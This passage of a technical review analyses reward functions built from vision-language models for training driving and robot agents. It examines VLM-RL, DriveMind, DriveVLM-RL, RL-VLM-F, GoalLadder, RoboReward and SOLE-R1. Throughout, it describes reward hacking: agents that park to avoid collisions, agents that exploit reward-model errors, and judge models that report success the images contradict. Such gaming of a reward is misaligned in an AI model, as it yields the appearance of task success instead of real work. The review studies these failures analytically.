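The 1 in this formula matters because a collision ends the episode. Suppose an ordinary frame has a similarity of 0.2 to the prompt and the discount is 0.99. A car that never crashes has a return of about 80, and one that crashes after 50 steps has about 32. *DriveMind*, a later driving method, writes LORD's reward as the negative similarity, without the 1. The two returns then become −20 and about −8, so the agent would do better to crash early. A separate penalty for collisions could correct this.

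*VLM-RL* reports that LORD first succeeded in HighwayEnv, a simpler simulator where the agent chooses among a few discrete actions. In CARLA, the agent controls steering, throttle and brake continuously, and Huang and colleagues found that the LORD agent averaged 0.08 km/h in training. When they added a reward for speed, the car averaged 18 km/h, but 92% of its training episodes included a collision.

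### A pair of sentences

VLM-RL uses a contrasting language goal, which pairs a description of the desired state with one of the undesired state. The positive prompt is "the road is clear with no car accidents" and the negative prompt is the collision sentence above. The score is

$$R_{\text{CLG}}(s)=\alpha\cos\big(f_I(o),f_T(l_{\text{pos}})\big)-\beta\cos\big(f_I(o),f_T(l_{\text{neg}})\big),\qquad \alpha+\beta=1$$

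Huang and colleagues set both weights to 0.5. Let **p** and **n** be the embeddings of the positive and negative prompts, and let t be the frame's position along the line between them, with t = 0 at **n** and t = 1 at **p**. The score then simplifies to

$$R_{\text{CLG}}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{n}\rVert^2\,\big(t-\tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

The contrasting score is close to VLM-RM's goal-baseline regularization at full strength, with the accident as the baseline. But VLM-RM's reward peaks at the goal prompt, while the contrasting score keeps rising beyond it.

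This score can rise even when similarity to both prompts falls, as long as similarity to the negative prompt falls further. So the paper's theorem, that an agent maximizing the score will both approach the positive prompt and move away from the negative one, doesn't follow. One of the paper's recordings shows a related failure when a car drifts off the road, which neither prompt mentions. The car's similarity to both prompts declines and the score stays roughly flat, so the agent gets almost no warning.

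The pair of sentences did better on collisions. In a rear-end crash, similarity to the clear-road sentence fell and similarity to the collision sentence rose as the cars got closer. In a side collision, similarity to the clear-road sentence hardly fell, but similarity to the collision sentence peaked, so the combined score still dropped. A second prompt can therefore make up for an error on the first, as long as one of them describes what went wrong.

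### Turning the score into a target speed

The contrasting score alone would still favour a parked car on an empty road. VLM-RL avoids this by using the score to set a target speed. The program first limits the score to the range from −0.03 to 0 and rescales it to a number r′ between 0 and 1. The target is r′ times the top speed v_max, and the reward is a product of four factors:

$$R=\Big(1-\frac{|v-r'\,v_{\max}|}{v_{\max}}\Big)\cdot f_{\text{centre}}\cdot f_{\text{angle}}\cdot f_{\text{stability}}$$

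The last three factors come from the simulator's readings and measure how close the car is to the middle of its lane, how well it is aligned with the road, and how steadily it holds its position. The agent also receives a sparse reward for completing the task.

Suppose a clear road gives r′ = 0.9. A parked car then gets a speed factor of 0.1, and a car at 90% of top speed gets 1. If a stopped vehicle ahead lowers r′ to 0.1, the parked car gets 0.9 and the fast one 0.2. The language now sets the car's target speed instead of defining the goal, and the formula provides the incentive to drive.

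This fixes several of the static goal's faults. Speed measures motion, which a still image lacks. Standing still on a clear road is no longer rewarded, and the target changes with the scene although the prompts stay the same. But most of the fix is hand-written. Three of the four factors contain no language, and a person chose how the fourth turns a score into a speed. Huang and colleagues nonetheless present VLM-RL as removing the need for explicit reward engineering.

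The score is limited to between −0.03 and 0. A score of 0 means that the image fits both sentences equally well, and this already gives the full target speed. Below 0, the collision sentence fits the image better than the clear-road sentence does, which is harmless after rescaling. The paper's pseudocode instead uses one minus the limited score, which would keep the target at or slightly above top speed for every image. This is probably a mistake in the write-up.

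### Results in CARLA

Huang and colleagues trained all agents in Town 2, a small European-style map, with 20 other vehicles. Each agent received an overhead map of its surroundings, its speed and controls, and the next 15 points of its route. An episode ended if the agent collided with something, strayed more than 3 metres from the centre line, or stayed below 1 km/h for 90 seconds. The CLIP model was ViT-bigG-14, the same size that had worked for the kneeling task.

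For testing, the researchers took the best checkpoint from each of three training runs and had it drive ten set routes:

| Reward | Average speed (km/h) | Route completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-SR | 0.53 | 2% | 0% |
| RoboCLIP (adapted) | 0.44 | 7% | 0% |
| VLM-RM | 0.20 | 2% | 0% |
| LORD | 0.17 | 2% | 0% |
| LORD with a speed reward | 18.9 | 87% | 67% |
| ChatScene (hand-written reward, SAC) | 17.7 | 88% | 73% |
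| Revolve (reward code from a language model) | 18.4 | 92% | 83% |
| VLM-RL, positive prompt only | 19.4 | 89% | 75% |
| VLM-RL, negative prompt only | 19.2 | 90% | 77% |
| VLM-RL, both prompts | 19.3 | 97% | 93% |

The first four agents barely moved. VLM-RM's agent covered an average of 36 metres and had the lowest collision speed in the comparison, 0.003 km/h, so by that measure alone it would be the safest driver. The rule that ends an episode after 90 seconds of standing still did not get these agents moving. Assuming ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, anything that happens 90 seconds later counts for about a ten-thousandth of its value, so the rule gives the agent almost no incentive to move.

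According to the paper's summary, VLM-RL had a 10.5% lower collision rate and 104.6% higher route completion than earlier methods. These percentages match comparisons with two different methods, though a reader could easily assume that a single method was the runner-up on both measures. Revolve had collisions in 76% of training episodes, against 68% for VLM-RL. LORD with a speed reward completed 2.15 routes per episode, against 4.4 for VLM-RL.

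VLM-RL also did well on maps it had not trained on. Its success rate was 100% in Town 1 and 87% in Towns 3 and 5, ahead of ChatScene and Revolve in all three towns. In Town 4, which has much longer routes, it tied with ChatScene at 70%.

### How much the language adds

With only the positive prompt, VLM-RL rewards similarity to one sentence, as VLM-RM does in its simplest form. With only the negative prompt, it uses LORD's idea. Agents trained on either score alone had a success rate of 0%. When the scores were multiplied by vehicle readings, the success rates rose to 75% and 77%, respectively. Using both prompts added another 16 to 18 points, so most of the improvement over the earlier CLIP rewards came from the vehicle readings and the target speed.

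The benefit of the second prompt is plausible but uncertain. If each of the three policies drove each route once, the gap between 77% and 93% is five routes out of 30, and chance would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. In training, policies also completed more routes per episode with both prompts (4.4) than with either prompt alone (about 3). However, single-prompt scores lie far outside the range from −0.03 to 0, so the researchers must have rescaled them differently. The paper doesn't give the limits they used, and badly chosen limits could make a single prompt look worse than it is.

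*VLM-RL* has no experiment that removes only the language. The closest one compares CLIP models of different sizes. During a recorded side collision, the smallest model's score stayed around −0.02, while the largest model's fell to −0.14. An agent trained on the smallest model still completed about as many routes as one trained on the largest, though at much lower speed. This would make sense if the smallest model's score is nearly constant. A score of −0.02 gives r′ = 0.33, so the car would be learning to follow its lane at a third of top speed, regardless of the image.

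This explanation also fits the other model sizes. The second-largest model produced an agent that drove at about 2 km/h and had the fewest collisions. Its scores may have been mostly below −0.03, where the target speed is set to zero. The researchers conclude that greater capacity helps the agent balance safety and efficiency, but a score range tuned for one model could produce the same pattern.

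The best sign that the language is useful is how the car reacts to traffic. VLM-RL's agent averaged 23.8 km/h on empty roads, 19.3 with 20 other vehicles and 16.1 with 40. ChatScene's speed fell only from 18.0 to 17.3, and Revolve's from 18.6 to 18.3. A target speed that drops near other cars would have this effect, but a constant high target might too, since traffic slows a fast car more than a slow one. The missing experiment matters because it could help tell these explanations apart.

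### Rewriting the prompts

VLM-RL's target speed changes with the scene, but its two sentences only ever ask about collisions. *DriveMind* (2025) tries to make the sentences change as well. It keeps a store of earlier image embeddings and measures how far the current one, v_t, is from its nearest neighbour in the store:

$$\Delta_t=\min_{v'\in\mathcal{B}}\lVert v_t-v'\rVert$$

When this novelty score passes a threshold, SmolVLM, a small vision-language model, writes two new prompts for the scene. The "present" prompt describes the current risk, and the "ideal" prompt describes what should happen instead. When a car ahead brakes suddenly, for example, the prompts are "Car ahead brakes suddenly, risking crash" and "Brake smoothly to keep safe distance". SmolVLM learns to write such pairs from examples written by GPT-4o-mini, a larger model.

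The reward adds four terms:

$$r_t=r_{\text{task}}+\rho_1\,r_{\text{speed}}f_{\text{centre}}f_{\text{angle}}f_{\text{stability}}+\rho_2\Big(\tfrac12\cos(v_t,u^I)-\tfrac12\cos(v_t,u^P)\Big)+\lambda\cos(\hat v_{t+1},u^I)$$

Here u^I and u^P are the embeddings of the ideal and present prompts, and v̂_{t+1} is a small network's prediction of the next frame's embedding. The last term rewards actions that should bring the scene closer to the ideal. The weights ρ₁ and ρ₂ are both 1, and λ is 0.05. *DriveMind* describes the product as a safety veto because it is zero if any factor is zero. But the language terms are outside the product, so a car that has left its lane can still earn reward from them.

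*DriveMind* reports a success rate of 97% in Town 2, against 93% for VLM-RL. The researchers also removed one part at a time:

| Version | Average speed (km/h) | Route completion | Collision speed (km/h) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 19.4 | 98% | 0.01 | 97% |
| Without the prediction term | 19.2 | 92% | 0.02 | 87% |
| Without the contrast between prompts | 17.6 | 82% | 1.66 | 67% |
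| Without the vehicle-state product | 0.58 | 2% | 0.14 | 0% |

Without the vehicle-state product, the car parks again, even though its prompts adapt to the scene. Without the contrast, it still succeeds on 67% of routes, compared with 97% when the contrast is included. This 30-point difference is the most direct estimate of what a language term adds to vehicle readings. The estimate is rough because the prediction term still uses the ideal prompt, and the paper describes the target speed only as appropriate to the context, so it may also depend on language.

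None of these versions keeps the prompts fixed, so the experiment doesn't test the method's main idea. The closest comparison is with VLM-RL, whose prompts never change. The gap there is 4 points, or about one route in 30. Removing the prediction term, which has a weight of 0.05, lowered the score by 10 points. Either that small term is surprisingly important or differences of this size arise by chance.

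*DriveMind* also scored 10,000 real dash-cam scenes, converted to views from above. The mean contrast was 0.118, close to the 0.130 in simulation, though the share of negative scores rose from 12% to 23%. The researchers take this as evidence that the reward transfers to real roads, but similar averages don't show that the right scenes got the high scores. A reward that ignored the image would also produce similar averages.

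### New errors from new prompts

Changing the prompts makes the reward less predictable for the agent. In *DriveMind*, the policy receives the map, the car's own state and the route, but not the current prompts. Suppose a frame has a contrast of 0.02 under the old prompt pair and −0.04 under the new one (invented figures). The agent's reward drops although its driving hasn't changed, and its inputs don't include the cause. Baumli and colleagues kept VLM-SR's negative prompts fixed throughout training to avoid this kind of randomness.

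The change may also push the agent to stay in familiar surroundings. A present prompt describes what is in the picture, so it should fit the picture well, and the contrast should fall just after SmolVLM writes the prompt. If so, the agent loses reward whenever it meets something new.

Prompts can also stay in use after the scene they describe has passed. According to the paper's pseudocode, when a scene is not novel, the program reuses the prompts from the most recent trigger. For example, a car might pass roadworks, get prompts about them, and then turn back into a familiar street. Because the street's embedding is similar to one already in the store, nothing triggers a new pair, and the reward is still based on the prompts about roadworks.

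Novelty doesn't reliably indicate danger either. A child stepping off the kerb changes only a few pixels in a view from above, while an unusual but empty junction may change the whole image. *DriveMind* acknowledges that its fixed threshold may trigger too often in cluttered scenes and miss hazards that develop slowly. Writing a pair of prompts takes about 3 seconds, during which a car travelling at 19 km/h covers 16 metres. If the simulator runs in real time, the prompts for a suddenly braking car arrive after it has stopped or crashed.

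Rewriting the sentences lets the goal change with the scene, but some of the new goals again describe processes, which CLIP has to match with a single image. The ideal prompts in the paper's examples include "Slow gently and maintain safe gap" and "Brake and steer to safe shoulder". A frame can show a safe gap, but it can't show that the car is slowing gently.

### Describing risks from several frames

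*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind VLM-RL, keeps that method's pair of fixed prompts, which CLIP applies to the view from above. It adds a second score for road users whose behaviour is hard to predict. A fast object detector checks the front camera for people, bicycles, motorcycles and eight kinds of animal. If it finds one, Qwen3-VL, a model that generates text, describes the risk from three recent frames, for example "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead".

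CLIP then compares the camera image o^cam with the fixed positive prompt and with the new description l_dyn:

$$R_{\text{dyn}}=\tfrac12\cos\big(f_I(o^{\text{cam}}),f_T(l_{\text{pos}})\big)-\tfrac12\cos\big(f_I(o^{\text{cam}}),f_T(l_{\text{dyn}})\big)$$

If the detector finds nothing, this score is zero. The program adds it to the fixed-prompt score, and the sum sets the target speed in the same kind of product as before. A collision brings a large penalty. Using the detector as a gate saves a lot of computation, because Qwen3-VL runs on only 11% of frames in quiet scenes and 66% in dense traffic. After training, the car drives with the policy alone.

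Qwen3-VL can detect motion because it receives several frames, but its output affects the reward only through CLIP's comparison of one frame with one sentence. The formula also subtracts the image's similarity to whatever Qwen3-VL writes. As an example of what distance measures miss, the paper contrasts a pedestrian standing on the pavement with one stepping into the road. If Qwen3-VL correctly writes "a pedestrian is waiting on the pavement", the sentence matches the image well, so the score falls much as it would for a pedestrian in the road. The car learns to slow down near people, which is sensible, but it may not learn when slowing down is necessary.

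The researchers added 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles to the traffic, and retrained every competing method. The averages at the end of training were:

| Reward | Average speed (km/h) | Routes per episode | Distance (m) | Episodes with a collision | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-SR | 1.5 | 0.51 | 53 | 2% | 42.7 |
| RoboCLIP (adapted) | 11.1 | 0.73 | 130 | 10% | 47.2 |
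| VLM-RM | 10.9 | 0.66 | 62 | 7% | 35.3 |
| LORD | 15.8 | 0.72 | 111 | 6% | 60.9 |
| Revolve-auto | 17.9 | 3.65 | 1,284 | 93% | 0.81 |
| VLM-RL | 22.5 | 2.77 | 807 | 41% | 1.50 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 23.1 | 3.97 | 1,347 | 19% | 1.61 |

The share of episodes with a collision is less than half as large for DriveVLM-RL as for VLM-RL. But DriveVLM-RL has no fewer collisions per kilometre, and Revolve-auto, whose reward is program code that a language model wrote and refined, has the fewest. A collision in 19% of episodes that average 1,347 metres would be about 0.14 collisions per kilometre, which doesn't match the reported rate, so the paper must compute the two measures over different data. The size of the gain in routes per episode is also unclear, because the caption to one set of training curves gives DriveVLM-RL 1.5 to 2 instead of 3.97.

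The researchers report that DriveVLM-RL had the highest success rate and an average collision speed of 1.75 km/h, compared with 10.09 km/h for the strongest CLIP-based competitor. Agents trained without the collision penalty still had few collisions, which the researchers attribute to semantic risk reasoning alone. But a collision ends the episode, and the reward without the penalty is never negative, so an agent that crashes still loses all the reward it would have received afterwards. At a discount factor of 0.99, that loss can be up to 100 times the reward for a single step.

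### What the rebuilt baselines measure

The driving papers compare their methods with ones built for other tasks, some of which they modified. The original RoboCLIP scores a whole episode with a video encoder. *VLM-RL* replaced this score with CLIP's similarity for each frame. *DriveVLM-RL* describes an average of CLIP similarities over the episode. *DriveMind* describes the negative of the average squared difference between each frame's similarity and 1. None of the three versions takes the order of frames into account, so these results don't show whether a video encoder would cope better with a process such as driving.

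*DriveMind* also leaves out VLM-SR's threshold, but these changed descriptions probably didn't affect its results. Its averages for all 14 competing methods are identical to those in *VLM-RL*, which would almost never happen if the methods had been trained from scratch. The figures therefore look copied, although *DriveMind* says that all the methods share its network and settings. The two papers' set-ups also differ in several ways, such as *DriveMind*'s agent seeing 10 points of the route ahead instead of 15. The 97% and 93% therefore come from separate papers, and the small difference between them may have nothing to do with the prompts.

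*DriveVLM-RL* retrained its competitors, and some drove much faster than before. VLM-RM's average speed in training was 0.15 km/h in the first paper and 10.9 km/h in the later one. LORD's rose from 0.08 to 15.8 km/h, and that of the plain collision penalty with SAC rose from 0.01 to 15.2 km/h. *DriveVLM-RL* says that LORD's agent avoids collisions by suppressing movement, which is inconsistent with an average speed of 15.8 km/h. At that speed, the car covers its 111 metres in about 25 seconds, and only 6% of episodes include a collision. Most likely, the car leaves its lane, which also ends the episode, although the average over three runs could come from one parked car and two fast ones.

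The agents may have found a second way to satisfy the same goal sentence. A car that drives off the road after 25 seconds has not collided with anyone, and neither has a car that never starts. Which behavior an agent learns seems to depend on details of the setup that have little to do with the goal's wording.

All the comparisons are also uneven, because the new methods use vehicle readings that the earlier CLIP rewards lacked. The comparisons are good evidence that a CLIP score alone isn't enough to train a car to drive. To find out which CLIP score is best, a researcher would have to put each one into the same reward product and tune its range separately.

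### Splitting a goal into stages

Outside driving, a designer can sometimes replace one difficult sentence with several easy ones, as Rocamonde and colleagues suggested. For example, "make tea" describes a process, but "the kettle is on the stove" and "the cup is full" describe states that a single frame can show and that are false at the start. According to *VLM-RL*, the 2024 method VLM-CaR breaks tasks into such sub-goals mainly to query a vision-language model less often.

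Each stage needs a reliable way to detect that it is finished, which was missing when the robot had to put corn in a pot. Adding stages adds chances to move on too early. If a detector is right about each stage 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it is right about all stages of a five-stage task only 59% of the time.

Walking could also be specified with two alternating prompts, one describing a pose with the left leg in front and the other a pose with the right leg in front. The program would switch prompts whenever the robot reached the current pose, so the agent would have to keep moving to earn reward. But CLIP would have to distinguish the left leg from the right, and it is bad at this kind of binding. A robot that shuffled its feet on the spot would also satisfy both prompts.

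Dividing a task into stages doesn't help with a condition such as avoiding collisions, which has no first or last step. A route can be divided into stages, and the agents in all three driving papers already receive theirs as a list of points on the road. The difficulty is with the conditions that must hold between those points, and Huang and colleagues consider safe driving hard to break into sub-goals for a vision-language model.

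## Fine-tuned encoders and models that judge in words

The driving papers changed the prompts and formulas used with CLIP but left its weights alone. Other researchers have changed the model, either by training a CLIP-style encoder on images from the task's domain or by replacing the similarity score with a larger model that compares images or grades videos. On robot tasks, these models usually give better rewards than unmodified CLIP, but they need more data or far more computation, and agents still learn to exploit their errors.

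### Encoders trained on the domain

Fine-tuning CLIP for rewards predates VLM-RM. In 2022, *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, by Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell, used CLIP to turn goal sentences into rewards for a simulated robot arm. Rocamonde and colleagues call this the first success of its kind in manipulation, but note that it required fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder on a dataset built for the robot's task.

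In the same year, Fan, Wang and colleagues released MineCLIP as part of *MineDojo*, a collection of tasks and data for the game Minecraft. They trained it on YouTube videos of people playing the game, paired with what the players said. Minecraft suits this approach because players had already published a huge number of narrated recordings. Narrated recordings of laboratory robots are much rarer, especially ones that show the robot failing.

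Fine-tuning an encoder only on good play is a problem because the training data has no failures from which it could learn to tell a success from a near miss. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned encoders on expert play in three games, and agents still did worse with the resulting similarity reward than without it. According to Wang and colleagues, users of CLIP-style rewards often have to fine-tune the model for each task.

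### Choosing the better of two pictures

To grade a single picture, a model needs some idea of what a 0.6 looks like. It needs no such scale to decide which of two pictures is closer to the goal. RL-VLM-F, the method of Wang and colleagues, learns a reward from these comparisons. It follows the procedure that Christiano and colleagues used with human contractors, but a vision-language model that answers in words does the comparing:

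1. The agent acts, and the program stores its camera images.
2. The program draws random pairs of images and asks the model to describe both, and to describe any difference in how well they achieve the goal.
3. A second prompt contains that answer and asks for a label: first image better, second image better, or no difference. The program discards pairs with no difference.
4. A small network learns from the labels to assign a reward to a single image.
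5. The program recomputes the reward of every stored transition, and SAC continues to train the policy.

The network r treats each label as the outcome of a softmax over the two images:

$$P(o_1 \text{ better than } o_0)=\frac{e^{r(o_1)}}{e^{r(o_0)}+e^{r(o_1)}}$$

Whereas CLIP's loss mostly contrasts a picture with captions about unrelated things, this loss contrasts two pictures of the same scene under the same goal, which is the distinction a reward has to make. It also tolerates some wrong labels. If the model picks the better of two kinds of image 80% of the time, the best-fitting difference in reward is log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. At 60% the difference shrinks to 0.41, but the better kind still scores higher. The order reverses only if the model makes a mistake more often than not, such as taking a hidden object for a lifted one.

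Wang and colleagues compared rewards on seven simulated tasks: CartPole, three Metaworld tasks and three that involve cloth, rope or water. Agents trained on similarity scores from CLIP or from BLIP-2, a newer image-and-text model, solved only CartPole. RoboCLIP with a goal sentence was tried only on the Metaworld tasks, where it did poorly. RL-VLM-F did better than all of these on every task. On every task except cloth folding, it also did at least as well as an agent whose preference labels came from the simulator's true reward.

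Another baseline changed only the question put to the large model, asking for a score between 0 and 1 for each image instead of a comparison between two. A network then learned to predict those scores. This did worse than comparisons on all seven tasks. In drawer opening, the model probably gave most images a 0, so the network learned to predict 0 everywhere. Comparing two failures can still be informative, because one drawer may be open a little further than the other.

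The test of CLIP was favorable to it in some ways and unfavorable in others. On the Metaworld tasks, Wang and colleagues started the gripper near the object and made the robot transparent in the images, which should have helped CLIP too by removing occlusion. But they don't give the size of the CLIP model, and in the kneeling experiments only the largest one worked. The goals were also worded differently. For sweeping a cube into a hole, CLIP received "The green cube is in the hole", while RL-VLM-F received "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole", which provides a way to rank two failures.

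The labels were right more often than wrong on every task, and they were generally more accurate when the two images differed more in progress. Images of two nearly finished attempts look much alike, so the feedback is probably least reliable close to the goal. Over an expert's recording, the learned reward was noisy, with many small dips, but it was good enough to train a policy.

### Finding a goal image step by step

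Zakharov and Whiteson (2025), in *GoalLadder*, used comparisons for a different purpose, which was to find a picture of the goal. The program keeps up to ten candidate images from the agent's own experience, each with a rating. In the Metaworld tasks, it takes five images from a recent episode every 500 steps, and Gemini 2.0 Flash compares each with the top-rated candidate. An image that wins joins the list. The program then has the model compare five pairs of candidates, and updates their ratings with the Elo system from chess:

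$$E_i=\frac{1}{1+10^{(e_j-e_i)/C}},\qquad e_i\leftarrow e_i+T(S_i-E_i)$$

Here e_i and e_j are the two ratings, E_i is the expected result for candidate i, and S_i is the actual result. In chess, S_i is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw. (The paper lists −1 for a win and 1 for a loss, probably by mistake, since that would lower a winner's rating.) With C = 400 and T = 32, two common values in chess, a candidate rated 1,200 that wrongly loses to one rated 1,000 drops to 1,176, and the other rises to 1,024. One wrong verdict therefore doesn't displace a good candidate, and later comparisons can correct it.

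Every 5,000 steps, the top-rated image o* becomes the target, and the reward is the negative distance to it:

$$R=-\lVert\psi(o_t)-\psi(o^*)\rVert$$

The encoder ψ compresses each image into 16 numbers. It learns from the agent's own unlabelled images, so neither CLIP nor Gemini has to score individual frames. GoalLadder goes back to comparing images with images, which had worked far better than text in the kitchen experiment of Cui and colleagues. The user writes only a sentence, and the search supplies the goal image. Because every candidate comes from a state the agent has already visited, the target can improve only when the agent happens to reach a better state.

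On CartPole, MountainCar and five Metaworld tasks, GoalLadder's success rate averaged about 95% over three runs each. RL-VLM-F reached about 45%, while VLM-RM and RoboCLIP with text failed to learn most of the tasks. On the drawer-opening task, GoalLadder also beat an agent trained on the simulator's own reward, because that agent sometimes reached the handle without learning to pull it. GoalLadder needed about 4,500 comparisons per Metaworld task, at a rate of ten every 500 steps. VLM-RM would have had to encode a frame for each of those roughly 225,000 steps.

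Zakharov and Whiteson attribute the weak result of RL-VLM-F to wrong labels and too little feedback. But they gave it at least one comparison per 100 steps, as often as in its original Metaworld experiments. They also left the robot visible in the images, so part of the drop may come from images that were harder to judge. Using unmodified images also affects VLM-RM, which had already failed on MountainCar in its original tests when the simulator used the standard line drawing.

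GoalLadder's reward relies on visual similarity, which Zakharov and Whiteson acknowledge can be a poor measure of progress. If the target image shows an arm beside an open drawer, an arm in the same place beside a closed drawer matches most of the image. The door-opening arm in *FuRL* got stuck in this kind of position. Zakharov and Whiteson also acknowledge that their method needs goals that a single image can show.

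### Grading a finished episode

A model that judges the whole video can take into account what happened before the last frame. *RoboReward* introduced two such models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Given an instruction and a video, they return a progress score from 1 (nothing relevant has changed) to 5 (every requirement is met).

The researchers chose this scale after a test in simulation. They trained a model to predict success, a continuous measure of progress, or the same measure divided into five levels, and used its predictions to improve robot policies on three tasks. Both kinds of progress score worked nearly as well as the true reward, while predicted success did much worse. More accurate reward models also produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

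Most public robot recordings show successes, so the researchers had to create failures without filming any. They did this in two ways:

- They kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure for "clean the pot on the stove".
- They kept the instruction and cut the video off early, so that it shows only partial progress.

The researchers used GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller general models, to plan the new instructions and check the resulting scores. They also added recordings from RoboArena, in which people had scored real successes and failures on one type of robot. The training set holds 45,072 scored episodes. Both models started from Qwen3-VL.

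For the benchmark, people checked 2,831 further episodes. The error in the table is the average distance between the predicted and the correct score, for 7 of the 22 models tested:

| Model | Error, all sources | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
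| Qwen3-VL 8B, not fine-tuned | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

GPT-5 mini's second place calls for some caution, because the model helped produce the labels outside RoboArena, and the people who checked those labels saw its reasoning. On RoboArena, where people gave the scores, it did slightly worse than a Qwen3-VL 8B that had not been fine-tuned.

The artificial failures also help less on RoboArena than the overall figures suggest. Training the 4B model without them raised its error from 0.845 to 1.450 over all sources, but on RoboArena the error fell slightly, from 0.806 to 0.797. The benchmark clearly shows that artificial failures teach a model to recognise other artificial failures, but it gives less evidence that they help it recognise the failures that a policy in training produces on an unfamiliar robot.

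An experiment on a real robot arm tested this more directly. The researchers started from a policy pretrained on demonstrations and trained it for 6,000 steps with each source of reward. They then ran 20 trials per task:

| Source of reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

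RoboReward clearly improved both policies. The size of the gap between it and the human reward is uncertain because, with 20 trials each, 50% and 75% differ by only five trials. The results don't carry over to every robot. *Robometer* reports that RoboReward counted corn that had landed beside the pot as a success.

Some of the mistakes resemble CLIP's. In one episode, the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave it 5 out of 5. When the researchers asked the model to describe the video, its description included the fingers closing around the handle and pulling. In another episode, the drawer did open, but the model gave it a 2, and its description ended with the gripper in front of the handle. CLIP's similarity score can be too high because a gripper near a handle looks like success. In the first episode, Gemini seems to have inferred the usual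 grasp and pull from the same evidence.

Fine-tuning on general robot data may not be enough for a new task either. *VLAW* used Qwen3-VL 4B to pick out successful recordings, but the researchers found it too inaccurate without further training. They fine-tuned it on attempts by their own robot that people had labelled for success. Describing the goal in a sentence was meant to make this kind of labelling unnecessary.

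### Scoring every step with reasoning

A score at the end of an episode barely helps a robot that starts with random actions, because nearly every episode would score 1. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model that scores progress at every time step. It receives the instruction, the first frame, the latest frames and its own previous estimate. It writes a short account of what has changed, then gives a number between −100 and 100. The reward is this number, clipped to a fixed range and rescaled.

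The researchers added failures to the training data. In simulation, they inserted random actions into expert recordings, so that the robot wandered off and sometimes recovered. They computed progress from the distances between gripper and object and between object and goal. Real videos don't include these distances, so the researchers played some stretches backwards, which made the robot appear to undo its work, and measured progress by each frame's position in the original recording. As a result, time spent waiting also counts as progress in these videos.

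This produced 1.2 million examples of reasoning from 41,000 videos. The researchers added general exercises on space and time, for a total of about 10 million images and video frames. They trained Qwen3-VL 8B first to reproduce the written reasoning, and then by reinforcement learning with a reward that falls as the predicted progress $\hat p$ moves away from the correct value p:

$$r_{\text{acc}}=\alpha\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\hat p-p|}{\tau}\right)$$

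The second stage matters because the number is only a small part of each answer, so a model trained only on the text can learn to write fluent explanations and still give inaccurate numbers.

In the main experiment, robots started from random policies and received rewards only from the model being tested. Across 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot, robots trained with SOLE-R1 reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini 3 Pro. Reward models that don't write out reasoning led to almost no success, except on a few Metaworld tasks, where RoboReward and Robometer were among those that passed 40%. These models include LIV, the encoder for robot control that works most like CLIP. Plain CLIP was not a baseline.

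The near-zero results for RoboReward don't contradict its earlier success, because the starting policy in that earlier experiment already completed 5% to 10% of its attempts, so there were some good episodes to reward. The success criterion in *SOLE-R1* is lenient. A task counts as solved if the condition holds at any step, so a robot that lifts a cube and immediately drops it passes, whereas VLM-RM's humanoid had to hold its pose for half the episode.

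Schroeder and colleagues also used the model to steer a pretrained policy towards one goal when the instruction was ambiguous. Success rose from 2% to a median of 12%, which is still low, although a sparse reward failed completely in this setting.

### Reward hacking and weak signals

An agent can fail because the reward model scores unsuccessful behaviour too highly or because its scores don't guide learning. Schroeder and colleagues separate these cases with two measurements of the trained policy. *Perceived success* is the highest progress that the model predicts in an episode, averaged over episodes. *True success* is the same average for the true reward. High perceived success with low true success indicates reward hacking. If both are low, the failure is *signal-limited*, which means that the model correctly predicts low progress but its scores are too flat or noisy to learn from.

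GPT-5 and the Gemini models failed mainly through reward hacking, while most of SOLE-R1's failures were signal-limited. Longer training may help an agent with a weak signal if it eventually happens to reach a state that the model scores higher. If an agent already gets high scores for failing, the reward gives it no incentive to change.

The distinction is harder to apply to CLIP. A predicted progress of 95% means the model rates the task as nearly done, but a designer can't interpret a similarity of 0.28 without knowing what real successes and near misses score in the same scene.

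The researchers also reviewed 100 recordings by hand and assigned each failure to its main cause:

| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Object's state unclear from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on an appearance that suggests success | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
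| Reported a success that the images contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The percentages are shares of each model's own failures, so they don't show that SOLE-R1 misses more contacts than GPT-5. The third row is the error most familiar from CLIP, giving credit when a gripper is only near a handle or an object is only lined up with its slot. It accounts for a similar share of failures in all four models. SOLE-R1 usually gave these states moderate scores rather than full marks, but an agent rewarded at every step can still get stuck in one if every way forward first lowers the score.

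The first two rows also match earlier examples, RoboCLIP's skipped frames and the peg hidden behind the robot's arm. SOLE-R1 receives a combined view from an external camera and one on the robot's wrist. GPT-5 and Gemini did better with the external camera alone. Given a combined view, they sometimes described several robots.

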